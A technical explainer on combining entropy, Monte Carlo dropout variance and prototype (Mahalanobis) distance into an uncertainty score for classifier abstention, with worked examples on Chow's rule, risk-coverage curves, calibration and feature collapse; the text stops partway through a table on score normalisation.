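# Combining entropy, Monte Carlo dropout variance and prototype distance into one uncertainty score for abstention and explanation

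## Why a classifier needs a score for withholding its answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to a species or a scan to a diagnosis. An uncertainty score is a number that accompanies the answer and is higher when the answer is less trustworthy. Signals of uncertainty include how evenly the predicted probabilities spread over the classes (entropy), how much those probabilities change when parts of the network switch off at random (Monte Carlo dropout variance), and how far the input lies from typical examples of each class (prototype distance). A composite score merges two or more signals into one number. If that number passes a threshold, the system raises a flag, which can lead it to withhold its answer (abstention), with or without referring the case to a person, or to give the user an explanation. Researchers have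 often compared the signals and sometimes combined two of them, but no standard formula joins all three, so the term "composite score" covers a family of designs.

### How a network comes to be confidently wrong

The layers of a neural classifier first turn the input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents the input inside the network. A final layer then computes one number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

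$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Doubling the logits raises the top probability to 0.997 without changing the order of the classes, so large logits are enough to produce near-certainty. The probabilities also sum to one over the training classes whatever the input, so a network that sorts apes from bears splits all the probability between ape and bear even when the input is an image of a house number.

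Many networks use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that multiplying almost any input by a growing factor makes the top probability tend to 1. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually stays in one of them. From then on, each class's logit changes at its own constant rate as the factor grows, so the gap between the largest logit and the rest widens without limit. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax only delays this, and a threshold on the softmax output cannot catch it.

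Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but a network can still be overconfident on images unlike its training data. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its top probability averaged 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

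Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which computes with distances, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training points, because its outputs fade with distance. For ReLU networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class whose probability exceeds those of the original classes far from the data.

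Confident errors occur on ordinary inputs too. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of web images, that the network EfficientNet misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with probability 83.14% and the other as "stone wall" with 87.63%. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a result by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with plentiful data and few parameters. The usual explanation, that large networks memorise their training data and then push confidence up, therefore cannot fully explain overconfidence.

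### Chow's rule

Withholding an answer has a price too: a person must look at the case, or nobody gets an answer. Chow, who worked on machine reading of characters in the 1950s, put both prices into one calculation, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) sets out the optimum rule. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection $c$. Answering with the most probable class has an expected cost equal to the probability that this class is wrong. Rejecting costs $c$ for certain. So the classifier should reject when

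$$1-\max_k p_k > c.$$

With $c = 0.1$, one error is as bad as ten rejections. The three-class example above has a top probability of 0.936, so answering has an expected loss of 0.064, which is below $c$, and the classifier answers. If the top probability were 0.85, the expected loss from answering would be 0.15, and rejecting would make it 0.05 lower. The rule would withhold both EfficientNet answers, whose stated chances of error were 0.169 and 0.124, but would release both if $c$ were 0.2.

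*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, with two classes and $c = 0.2$, Chow's rule only requires establishing whether a class has a probability above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. Estimation errors matter when they move a case across the threshold. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and a separate threshold for each class works better.

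The right score also depends on the cost. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) derives the score from the cost the user will incur. When all errors cost the same, it is $1-\max_k p_k$. Under logarithmic loss, which grades a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class, it is the entropy. A composite of entropy, dropout variance and distance is in general neither, so it can't be compared directly with $c$. It first has to be converted into a probability of error, or the threshold has to be chosen on data.

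### Ten predictions in order of their score

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) treats a classifier that may abstain as a classifier paired with a selection function, which equals 1 where the system answers and 0 where it abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The table applies both measures to ten invented predictions, ordered from most to least trusted. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk of a system that answers that case and all the cases above it.

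| Case | Score | Answer | Input | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | right | familiar | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | right | familiar | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | right | familiar | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | wrong | familiar | 0.4 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.12 | right | familiar | 0.5 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.20 | right | familiar | 0.6 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.30 | right | familiar | 0.7 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.45 | wrong | familiar | 0.8 | 0.250 |
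| 9 | 0.60 | right | unfamiliar | 0.9 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.80 | wrong | unfamiliar | 1.0 | 0.300 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Rejecting more cases usually lowers the risk, but not always, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes. In the table, the risk rises from 0.143 at coverage 0.7 to 0.25 at coverage 0.4, because case 4 is a wrong answer with a low score. An operator can set a limit on either risk or coverage. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, distinguish systems that maximise coverage subject to a maximum risk from systems that minimise risk subject to a minimum coverage. In the table, a maximum risk of zero allows a coverage of 0.3, and a minimum coverage of 0.7 leads to a risk of 0.143.

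AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Three wrong and seven right answers make 21 pairs. Among the wrong answers, case 4 scores above three of the right answers, case 8 above six and case 10 above all seven. The wrong answer therefore has the higher score in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. Random scores would give 0.5.

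AUROC ignores how many errors there are, so it can mislead when a method changes the classifier's predictions and therefore its errors, as averaging over dropout passes does. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found an example in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* when they compared dropout with ConfidNet, an add-on network that estimates the probability of the true class. ConfidNet had the better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and performed better when they assessed accuracy and error detection together. They therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve. In the table, this area is roughly the average of the last column, 0.153.

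That area has a distortion of its own. Case 4 raises the selective risk at every coverage from 0.4 upwards, most of all where few answers share the denominator, and this one error accounts for 0.110 of the 0.153. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore puts a different quantity on the vertical axis, the errors that get through as a share of all inputs. With accuracy $a$, the area under the new curve is

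$$(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

For the table, this comes to 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095, compared with 0.15 for random scores. Even with a perfect order, the 0.045 would remain, and only a more accurate classifier can reduce it.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs

An AUROC also depends on which cases the score is meant to flag. Cases 9 and 10 are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike the training data, and both score higher than all eight familiar inputs. The score therefore has a perfect AUROC of 1 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but its AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 0.76, because it ranks a correct answer to an unfamiliar input above two wrong answers to familiar ones.

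Case 9 is realistic. Jaeger and colleagues describe a similar problem for a classifier that labels images as apes or bears. An ape of a breed absent from the training set is a new input, but "ape" is still the right answer, whereas either answer is wrong for a meerkat. They object that much research on out-of-distribution detection has the stated aim of catching a classifier's failures but tests only whether a method detects outliers.

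Their benchmark partly supports the objection. The plain top softmax probability, or its average over dropout passes, was best or close to best on familiar test data and under every shift except new classes. Distance was useful in fewer cases. For a vision transformer, a recent type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10, they compared the top probability with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely features vary and how they correlate. On familiar images, the area under the risk-coverage curve, in thousandths and with lower values better, was 0.95 for the probability and 1.48 for the distance. The distance did better with new classes from Tiny ImageNet, at 185 against 208, but slightly worse with house numbers, at 410 against 404.

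Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, which is abstaining on inputs near the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, which is abstaining on inputs far from the training data. They observe that few works try to merge the two. A composite score that includes both entropy and prototype distance is one such attempt.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two kinds of rejection correspond, in theory, to two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would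 remove the uncertainty about the word. A single probability doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, since the probability of heads is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias, averaged over every possible bias.

This usual argument for adding dropout variance or distance to entropy is weaker than it looks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves hold that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. Two classes may overlap when the model has one measurement and separate completely when it has a second, which removes the "irreducible" uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty using densities, information measures and variances, which are different quantities. It proposes starting from the decision and its loss and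 deriving the measure from them.

Experiments have not supported the labels either. Jaeger and colleagues compared the average entropy of single dropout passes, which the literature ties to aleatoric uncertainty, with mutual information, which reflects disagreement between passes and is tied to epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric measure generally did better on familiar data, as expected, but the epistemic measure did not outperform it under distribution shift.

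### Ranking and calibration

A score can rank cases perfectly without being a probability. Suppose the three wrong answers in the table had scores of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the seven right ones all scored lower. The AUROC would be 1. But if we read the scores as probabilities of error, the three wrong answers would have a risk of only 3 to 5%, and Chow's rule with $c = 0.1$ would release all three.

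A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Older networks were mostly overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that newer image networks were underconfident on ImageNet. One of these, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%), but its average gap between confidence and accuracy was larger (0.094 against 0.038) because it was underconfident. Under distribution shift, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both old and new networks. Whether a network is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on the model and the data, so a designer has to measure it.

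Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Jaeger and colleagues treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks, while Estienne and colleagues call it a "major flaw" that the area under the risk-coverage curve rewards only the order of the scores. The answer seems to depend on how the threshold is chosen. An operator who sets it at a percentile of held-out scores, to reach a chosen coverage, needs only the order, but one who derives it from a cost needs the scores themselves to be accurate. If the system treats the scores in the table as accurate and $c = 0.1$, it answers cases 1 to 4, makes one error and rejects six inputs, at an average cost of 0.16 per input. Rejecting every input would have cost 0.10, and a threshold just below case 4's score would have cost 0.07. Ten cases are too few to establish that a score is miscalibrated, but they show that a fairly good ranking with a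 badly placed threshold can be worse than having no classifier.

Rounding can also disrupt the ranking of predictions by confidence. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of an accurate network's top probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC for detecting errors of 0.859 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.949 in 64-bit.

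Designers can use entropy, dropout variance and prototype distance in three ways. They can combine the signals by a fixed formula, such as averaging percentile ranks (the share of reference cases that score lower). They can learn the combination from past right and wrong answers, or derive it from the losses assigned to errors and rejections. Or they can keep the signals separate, perhaps using only one. The choice depends on three disputed points: whether the signals catch different errors, since merging them gains little if they all rank cases the same way; whether a combined score can be calibrated so that its threshold holds on new data; and whether a high score should lead to an explanation, a human review or a refusal.

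## What entropy, dropout variance and prototype distance each measure

One trained network can supply all three signals. Four invented inputs, A to D, to a network with three classes illustrate how they differ.

### Entropy

For class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For three classes the maximum is 1.10. Input A is a clear case with probabilities (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). Its three terms are 0.049, 0.105 and 0.078, so its entropy is 0.23. Input B is ambiguous, with probabilities (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) and an entropy of 0.86. Calculating entropy adds almost no computation because the system already computes the probabilities for its answer.

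Entropy gives no warning when the network is confidently wrong, as ReLU networks can be far from their training data.

With three or more classes, entropy does not always rank answers by their risk of error, even when the probabilities are accurate. Probabilities of (0.55, 0.45, 0) have an entropy of 0.69, while (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) have an entropy of 0.82. The first answer has lower entropy but is wrong 45% of the time, compared with 30% for the second.

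### Dropout variance

Dropout is a training technique against overfitting. At each training step, every unit in the chosen layers outputs zero with a fixed probability, the dropout rate. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and rescale the weights to compensate, so that the network gives one fixed answer in what we can call an ordinary pass. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave dropout on instead and run the same input through the network $T$ times, with different units off each time. This is Monte Carlo dropout. If pass $t$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_k^{(t)}$, and $\bar p_k$ is the mean over passes, the dropout variance is

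$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_k^{(t)}-\bar p_k\right)^2.$$

Inputs A and B each get the same probabilities on every pass, so their variance is 0. Input C's probabilities alternate between (0.91, 0.04, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05). Their mean is (0.48, 0.47, 0.05), the same as B's probabilities, but on every pass the probabilities of the first two classes each differ from their mean by 0.43. The variance is 0.185 for each of those classes and 0 for the third, which averages to 0.123 over the three classes.

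V measures only how much the passes differ, so it misses uncertainty that they share. B is close to a coin toss, but V is 0 because every pass gives the same probabilities. V also misses any error that all the thinned networks share.

Computing dropout variance takes $T$ forward passes, while entropy takes one. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run concurrently, so the user need not wait longer, although the hardware still does $T$ times the work. If only the last layers use dropout, the earlier layers need to run only once.

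Three settings affect the result:

- **Dropout rate.** Suppose a unit adds $a$ to a logit when it is on and nothing when it is off. With dropout rate $q$, its contribution has variance $a^2q(1-q)$. For $a=2$ this is 0.36 at a rate of 0.1 and 1.0 at a rate of 0.5. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, derives the same factor for linear regression. Engineers often choose the rate for accuracy, and that choice also fixes the scale of the uncertainty signal.
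- **Placement.** Gal and Ghahramani's theory assumes dropout before every layer of weights. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, let the network learn a separate rate for each layer, and on a set of small regression problems the rate at the input layer always fell to practically zero. Noise in early layers and noise in late ones are evidently not interchangeable.
- **Number of passes.** More passes reduce the sampling error without changing the quantity they estimate. If each pass on input C lands on one of its two answers at random, there is one chance in 16 that five passes all agree. C would then have a variance of 0 and look about as safe as A. With 30 passes, the chance is negligible.

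### Predictive entropy already includes disagreement

Once there are several passes, "entropy" can mean two things. Predictive entropy is $H(\bar p)$, the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Expected entropy is the average of the entropies of the single passes. To relate them, write $\bar p_k$ outside the logarithm as an average over passes:

$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_k p_k^{(t)}\ln \bar p_k.$$

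Then subtract and add $\ln p_k^{(t)}$ inside the sum:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H\!\left(p^{(t)}\right)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_k p_k^{(t)}\ln\frac{p_k^{(t)}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

Mutual information is the average divergence of each pass's prediction from the mean prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all passes agree. B and C have the same predictive entropy, 0.86, but different mutual information. For B, all of the 0.86 is expected entropy, so mutual information is zero. For C, the two passes have entropies of 0.36 and 0.39, which average 0.38, and the remaining 0.48 is mutual information.

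A composite score that adds dropout variance to predictive entropy therefore counts disagreement twice. C's entropy of 0.86 already includes 0.48 nats of disagreement, and the variance of 0.123 raises the score again for the same disagreement. If mutual information replaces variance, the sum equals expected entropy plus twice the mutual information, or 1.33 for C. A designer may want to give disagreement that much weight, but should know that a weight of one on each signal gives disagreement a weight of two.

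Entropy from a single ordinary pass avoids the double count, because one set of probabilities contains no disagreement between passes. It can still be high for inputs on which the random passes disagree. If dropout acts only just before the final layer, the ordinary pass computes the average of the logits over all the random passes. For C, this gives probabilities of about (0.47, 0.42, 0.11) and an entropy of 0.96. Expected entropy, which is 0.38 for C, is better to combine with a measure of disagreement, but it requires the extra passes.

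Variance and mutual information are closely related. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, approximate the entropy around the mean probabilities with a second-order Taylor expansion. The first-order terms average to zero, because deviations from a mean do. The second derivative of $-p\ln p$ is $-1/p$, so

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}.$$

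On 7,948 retinal photographs, with a Bayesian network that did not use dropout, the approximation and the exact value had a correlation of 0.988.

Each class's term in this sum is its share of the disagreement. The variance of a probability with mean $\bar p_k$ cannot exceed $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$, so it must vanish near 0 and 1 however much the logits vary between passes. Dividing by the mean corrects this near 0. If one class's probability moves between 0 and 0.04 and another's between 0.48 and 0.52, both have a variance of 0.0004, even though only the first falls to zero in some passes. The first class's term is 0.01, 25 times the second's. With two classes the sum becomes $\mathrm{Var}/\big(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$, which corrects the variance at both ends. The correction matters in medicine, where the dangerous class is often a rare one with a low mean probability.

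The correction factor $1/\bar p_k$ matters most when probabilities are small, but there it also magnifies the approximation's error. For Monte Carlo dropout on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the sum came to 1.89 times the exact mutual information. Toure and Stephens offer a warning indicator that compares the skewness of each class's probabilities with their variance, but it misses some errors. For C, the approximation gives 0.39 against a true 0.48, yet the indicator gives no warning because C's two answers lie symmetrically around the mean, which makes the skewness zero. Since the exact value needs only the same passes and a few more logarithms, the approximation is worth using mainly for its breakdown by class.

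### Is dropout Bayesian inference?

Bayesian inference gives a network a probability distribution over its weights, the posterior, which narrows as data accumulate. The exact posterior of a large network is too hard to compute, so variational inference searches for the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Gal and Ghahramani use a family in which each unit's outgoing weights are either at their learned values or all zero. They show that ordinary dropout training approximately minimises the divergence between a distribution in this family and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. If the approximation is good, dropout variance measures epistemic uncertainty and should fall as training data accumulate.

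Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argue in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that dropout variance need not fall as the amount of data grows. Dropout training minimises an average loss at a fixed dropout rate. Duplicating every training example leaves that average unchanged, so the best weights and the spread of the predictions also stay the same. A Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would become more certain. With a uniform prior, the posterior for a coin's bias has a standard deviation of 0.14 after 6 heads in 10 tosses and 0.05 after 60 in 100.

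Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived". Real data collection brings new examples, which change the weights and can change the variance. The lemma also holds the penalty on large weights constant, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation that penalty gets weaker as the number of examples grows. This difference does little to defend dropout, because a weaker penalty tends to allow larger weights, which increase the variance at a fixed dropout rate.

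*Concrete Dropout*, which Gal co-wrote, had addressed the same weakness a year earlier. Gal and colleagues explain that a network with a fixed dropout rate can become more certain only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to fit the data. They therefore replace the on-off choice for each unit with a smooth approximation, so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights. On data from a straight line with added noise, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also fell. The decline in the rates is modest for a thousandfold increase in data. In the linear case that *Deep Insights* analyses, the best rate reaches zero only in the limit of infinite data. Osband and colleagues accept that learned rates improve the approximation but note that there is no guarantee of how fast the error shrinks.

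A more technical difficulty is that the divergence between dropout's distribution and the usual Gaussian prior is infinite, because dropout puts all its probability on isolated points while the Gaussian is spread continuously. *Deep Insights* avoids this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian, but notes that the narrower the Gaussians are, the looser the resulting bound on the quality of the model becomes. Its experiments suggest that this looseness matters. For one setting of the noise level, the bound was better with a dropout rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but the model without dropout predicted the test data better.

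*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) proposes a different interpretation, in which each thinned network stands in for one trained on a different resample of the data. It also notes that switching units off after training does not perfectly reproduce the effect of training on resampled data. It is safest to describe dropout variance literally, as a measure of how sensitive an answer is to the random removal of units. The Bayesian derivation does not settle whether that sensitivity is high where the network lacks knowledge, so this has to be tested on data.

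### Prototype distance

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, wanted a classifier that could handle new classes after seeing only a few examples of each. They represent class $k$ by the mean feature vector of its $N_k$ examples,

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} f(x_i),$$

where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$, and compute class probabilities as a softmax over the negative squared distances to these prototypes. The mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples. It can still be a poor representative. If a class forms two separate clusters, its mean may lie in the gap between them, where there are no examples at all. Several prototypes per class would help, but as Snell and colleagues note, someone then has to divide each class into groups.

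Straight-line distance treats every feature alike. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance instead:

$$D(x)^2 = \min_k\,\left(f(x)-\mu_k\right)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(f(x)-\mu_k\right).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training features around their own class means, pooled over all classes. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a shift of 5 units counts as a distance of 5 along the first and 0.5 along the second.

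The method works on an existing network without retraining. It requires one run through the training set to compute the means and $\Sigma$, one matrix inversion, and a comparison with each class mean for every new input. Lee and colleagues' full version also slightly perturbs the input and combines distances from several layers, with weights learned on validation examples. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC was 89.9% for the top softmax probability, 93.9% for the formula above and 99.1% for the full version. The additions can therefore contribute more than the distance to a published "Mahalanobis" result.

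*Igeood* (2022) observes that $\Sigma$ often lacks full rank and that implementations then use a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse. Lacking full rank means that the training features do not vary at all in some directions, and the pseudo-inverse gives those directions zero weight. An input that differs from the training data only in those directions therefore gets no extra distance, even though such a difference is a strong sign of novelty.

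Input D has A's probabilities but lies far from every prototype. To see how this is possible, take Snell and colleagues' classifier and expand the squared distance:

$$-\lVert f(x)-\mu_k\rVert^2 = -f(x)^{\top}f(x) + 2\mu_k^{\top}f(x) - \mu_k^{\top}\mu_k.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. If A's squared distances to the three prototypes are 1, 4.46 and 4.86, its probabilities are (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). Adding 99 to each squared distance gives D, with 100, 103.46 and 103.86. D has the same probabilities as A because the differences are unchanged, but its distance to the nearest prototype is 10 instead of 1. The same can happen with an ordinary softmax layer. Three classes have only two independent differences between logits, so a feature vector with hundreds of dimensions can move a long way without altering either. If the units responsible for the move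 have equal weights for all classes, switching them off doesn't change the probabilities, and D's dropout variance is 0 as well.

The table gives the raw scores, with plausible distances chosen for B and C.

| Input | Probabilities over passes | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Dropout variance | Prototype distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
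| B, ambiguous | (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C, unstable | (0.91, 0.04, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) in turn | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| D, unfamiliar | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Distance alone separates D from A, but it barely reflects the problem with B, which is about equally close to two prototypes. Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024) measure ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately in *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*. Their network samples its prototypes from learned distributions, so an input has a range of distances to each class. Overlap between the ranges for the most likely class and another class indicates ambiguity, and a large distance even to the nearest class indicates unfamiliarity.

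Lee and colleagues justify the Mahalanobis distance by the same cancellation. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes share one covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They infer that the features of a softmax network "might" be Gaussian, but many other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. As support, they found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was as accurate as using the softmax. This shows that the nearest mean is usually the right one, but it is little evidence that a distance of 10 is ten times as alarming as a distance of 1, or alarming at all.

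### Feature collapse

Every version of the distance assumes that different inputs have different features. Training does not ensure this, because it rewards a network only for separating the known classes. A network that tells cats from dogs by the shape of their ears could give a fox the features of a dog. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, describe this failure, feature collapse, as the mapping of out-of-distribution inputs to features like those of the training data. Changing the distance metric cannot fix it, because two inputs with identical features are the same distance from every prototype. Dropout that acts only after the feature layer has the same limitation, since identical features produce the same spread of predictions.

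One remedy is to train the network so that distances between features keep some relation to distances between inputs. Formally, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

with $L_1$ above zero. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features.

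Spectral normalisation imposes such bounds with little extra computation. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and dividing the matrix by this number limits the stretch to 1. This alone gives only an upper bound, because a matrix that stretches no vector can still shrink some vectors a great deal. The lower bound comes from residual layers, which add their result to their input and so output $x+g(x)$. If normalisation keeps the stretch of $g$ below some $c<1$, then $g$ can cancel at most a fraction $c$ of the difference between two inputs, and at least $1-c$ of it survives. This explains why, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the technique requires residual layers. The alternative, a penalty on the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, works with other designs but makes training take much more computation.

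The guarantee is limited. With $c=0.5$ and ten residual layers, the lower bound is $0.5^{10}$, or about a thousandth, of the original difference. A network that compresses an image into fewer numbers than it has pixels must also map some different images to the same features, so the condition cannot hold across the whole network. The guarantee also applies to pixel distance, which can be large between a photograph and a slightly shifted copy.

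Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that a small upper bound makes collapse worse. They cite a theorem that, for Gaussian inputs, a function's outputs cluster more tightly around their mean the less the function can stretch the distances between inputs. But dividing every feature by ten would also cluster the outputs more tightly, without making any two inputs harder to tell apart or changing the Mahalanobis distance. The theorem concerns the scale of the features, and collapse is a loss of differences relative to that scale. Their method drops the constraint and learns the prototypes during training, with added losses that push dissimilar inputs apart. Like spectral normalisation, it has to be part of the training. Mahalanobis distance is convenient mainly because it can be added to a finished network, but a designer who does this has to take the features as they are.

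## First view: combine the signals by a fixed formula

Designers who combine the signals argue that a classifier makes errors on two kinds of input, those near the boundary between classes, where entropy is high, and those far from the training data, where prototype distance is high. A score that uses only one of these signals therefore misses one kind of error.

Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, illustrate this with two crescent-shaped classes of points. The Mahalanobis distance was high outside the crescents but low in the gap between them. Entropy was high in the gap, and their combined score was high in both areas.

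The designer chooses the form of a fixed formula in advance and usually sets the weights by judgment. The formula needs few or no labelled errors, and anyone can recompute the score by hand.

### Why raw scores cannot be added

The simplest formula adds the three raw scores. For inputs A (clear), B (ambiguous), C (unstable) and D (unfamiliar), the sums are 1.23, 2.06, 2.18 and 10.23. Distance makes up almost all of D's total. C's dropout variance of 0.123 is more than half the maximum possible with three classes, yet it hardly changes C's total. Some implementations use the squared distance, which would raise D's total to 100.23.

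The signals have different ranges because they are measured in different units. *Better than Average* (2026) divides entropy by its maximum, $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The limits then match, but typical values are still not comparable. If a model splits its probability evenly between two classes, the result is 0.63 when there are three classes and 0.10 when there are 1,000.

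Dropout variance has a much smaller maximum. The limit of $\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$ on each class's variance gives the largest total when every mean is $1/K$. The average over classes is then

$$V_{\max}=\frac{K-1}{K^2},$$

which is 0.25 for two classes, 0.22 for three and about 0.01 for 100. It is easy to overlook this dependence on $K$. *Ultra-lightweight uncertainty-aware ensemble for large-scale multi-class medical MRI diagnosis* uses the same kind of average for five networks and 40 classes, gives its maximum as about 0.25 and calls scores above 0.04 high. Five networks disagree most when each puts all its probability on a different class. Five classes then have a variance of 0.16 and the other 35 have none, so the average is 0.02, or 0.025 if the variance formula divides by four instead of five. By the printed formula, no scan could count as highly uncertain.

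In practice, variance can be far below its maximum. *GRAPE* (2026), a system for diagnosing medical images with prototypes, measured how much its similarity scores varied over 30 dropout passes. Raising the warning threshold from 0.0001 to 0.0005 cut the false-alarm rate from 25.1% to 0.5%. Differences that small would barely change a sum that includes entropy. The range of the variance also depends on the dataset, the network and the number of passes, which is why *DeepHistoClass*, a classifier of tissue images, normalises its uncertainty before comparing set-ups. Prototype distance, unlike variance, has no upper limit.

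### Min-max scaling, z-scores and percentile ranks

Normalisation puts the signals on one scale by comparing each new value $u$ with the values in a reference set. Min-max scaling uses the smallest and largest reference values, and the z-score uses their mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$u_{\text{min-max}}=\frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}},\qquad u_{z}=\frac{u-m}{s}.$$

The percentile rank is the share of reference cases with a lower value.

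Suppose 1,000 reference cases have prototype distances between 0.8 and 2.0, with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. A corrupted image at a distance of 50 then replaces one of them.

| Scaling of the distance | A (1.0) | C (1.2) | D (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, clean set | 0.17 | 0.33 | 7.67 |
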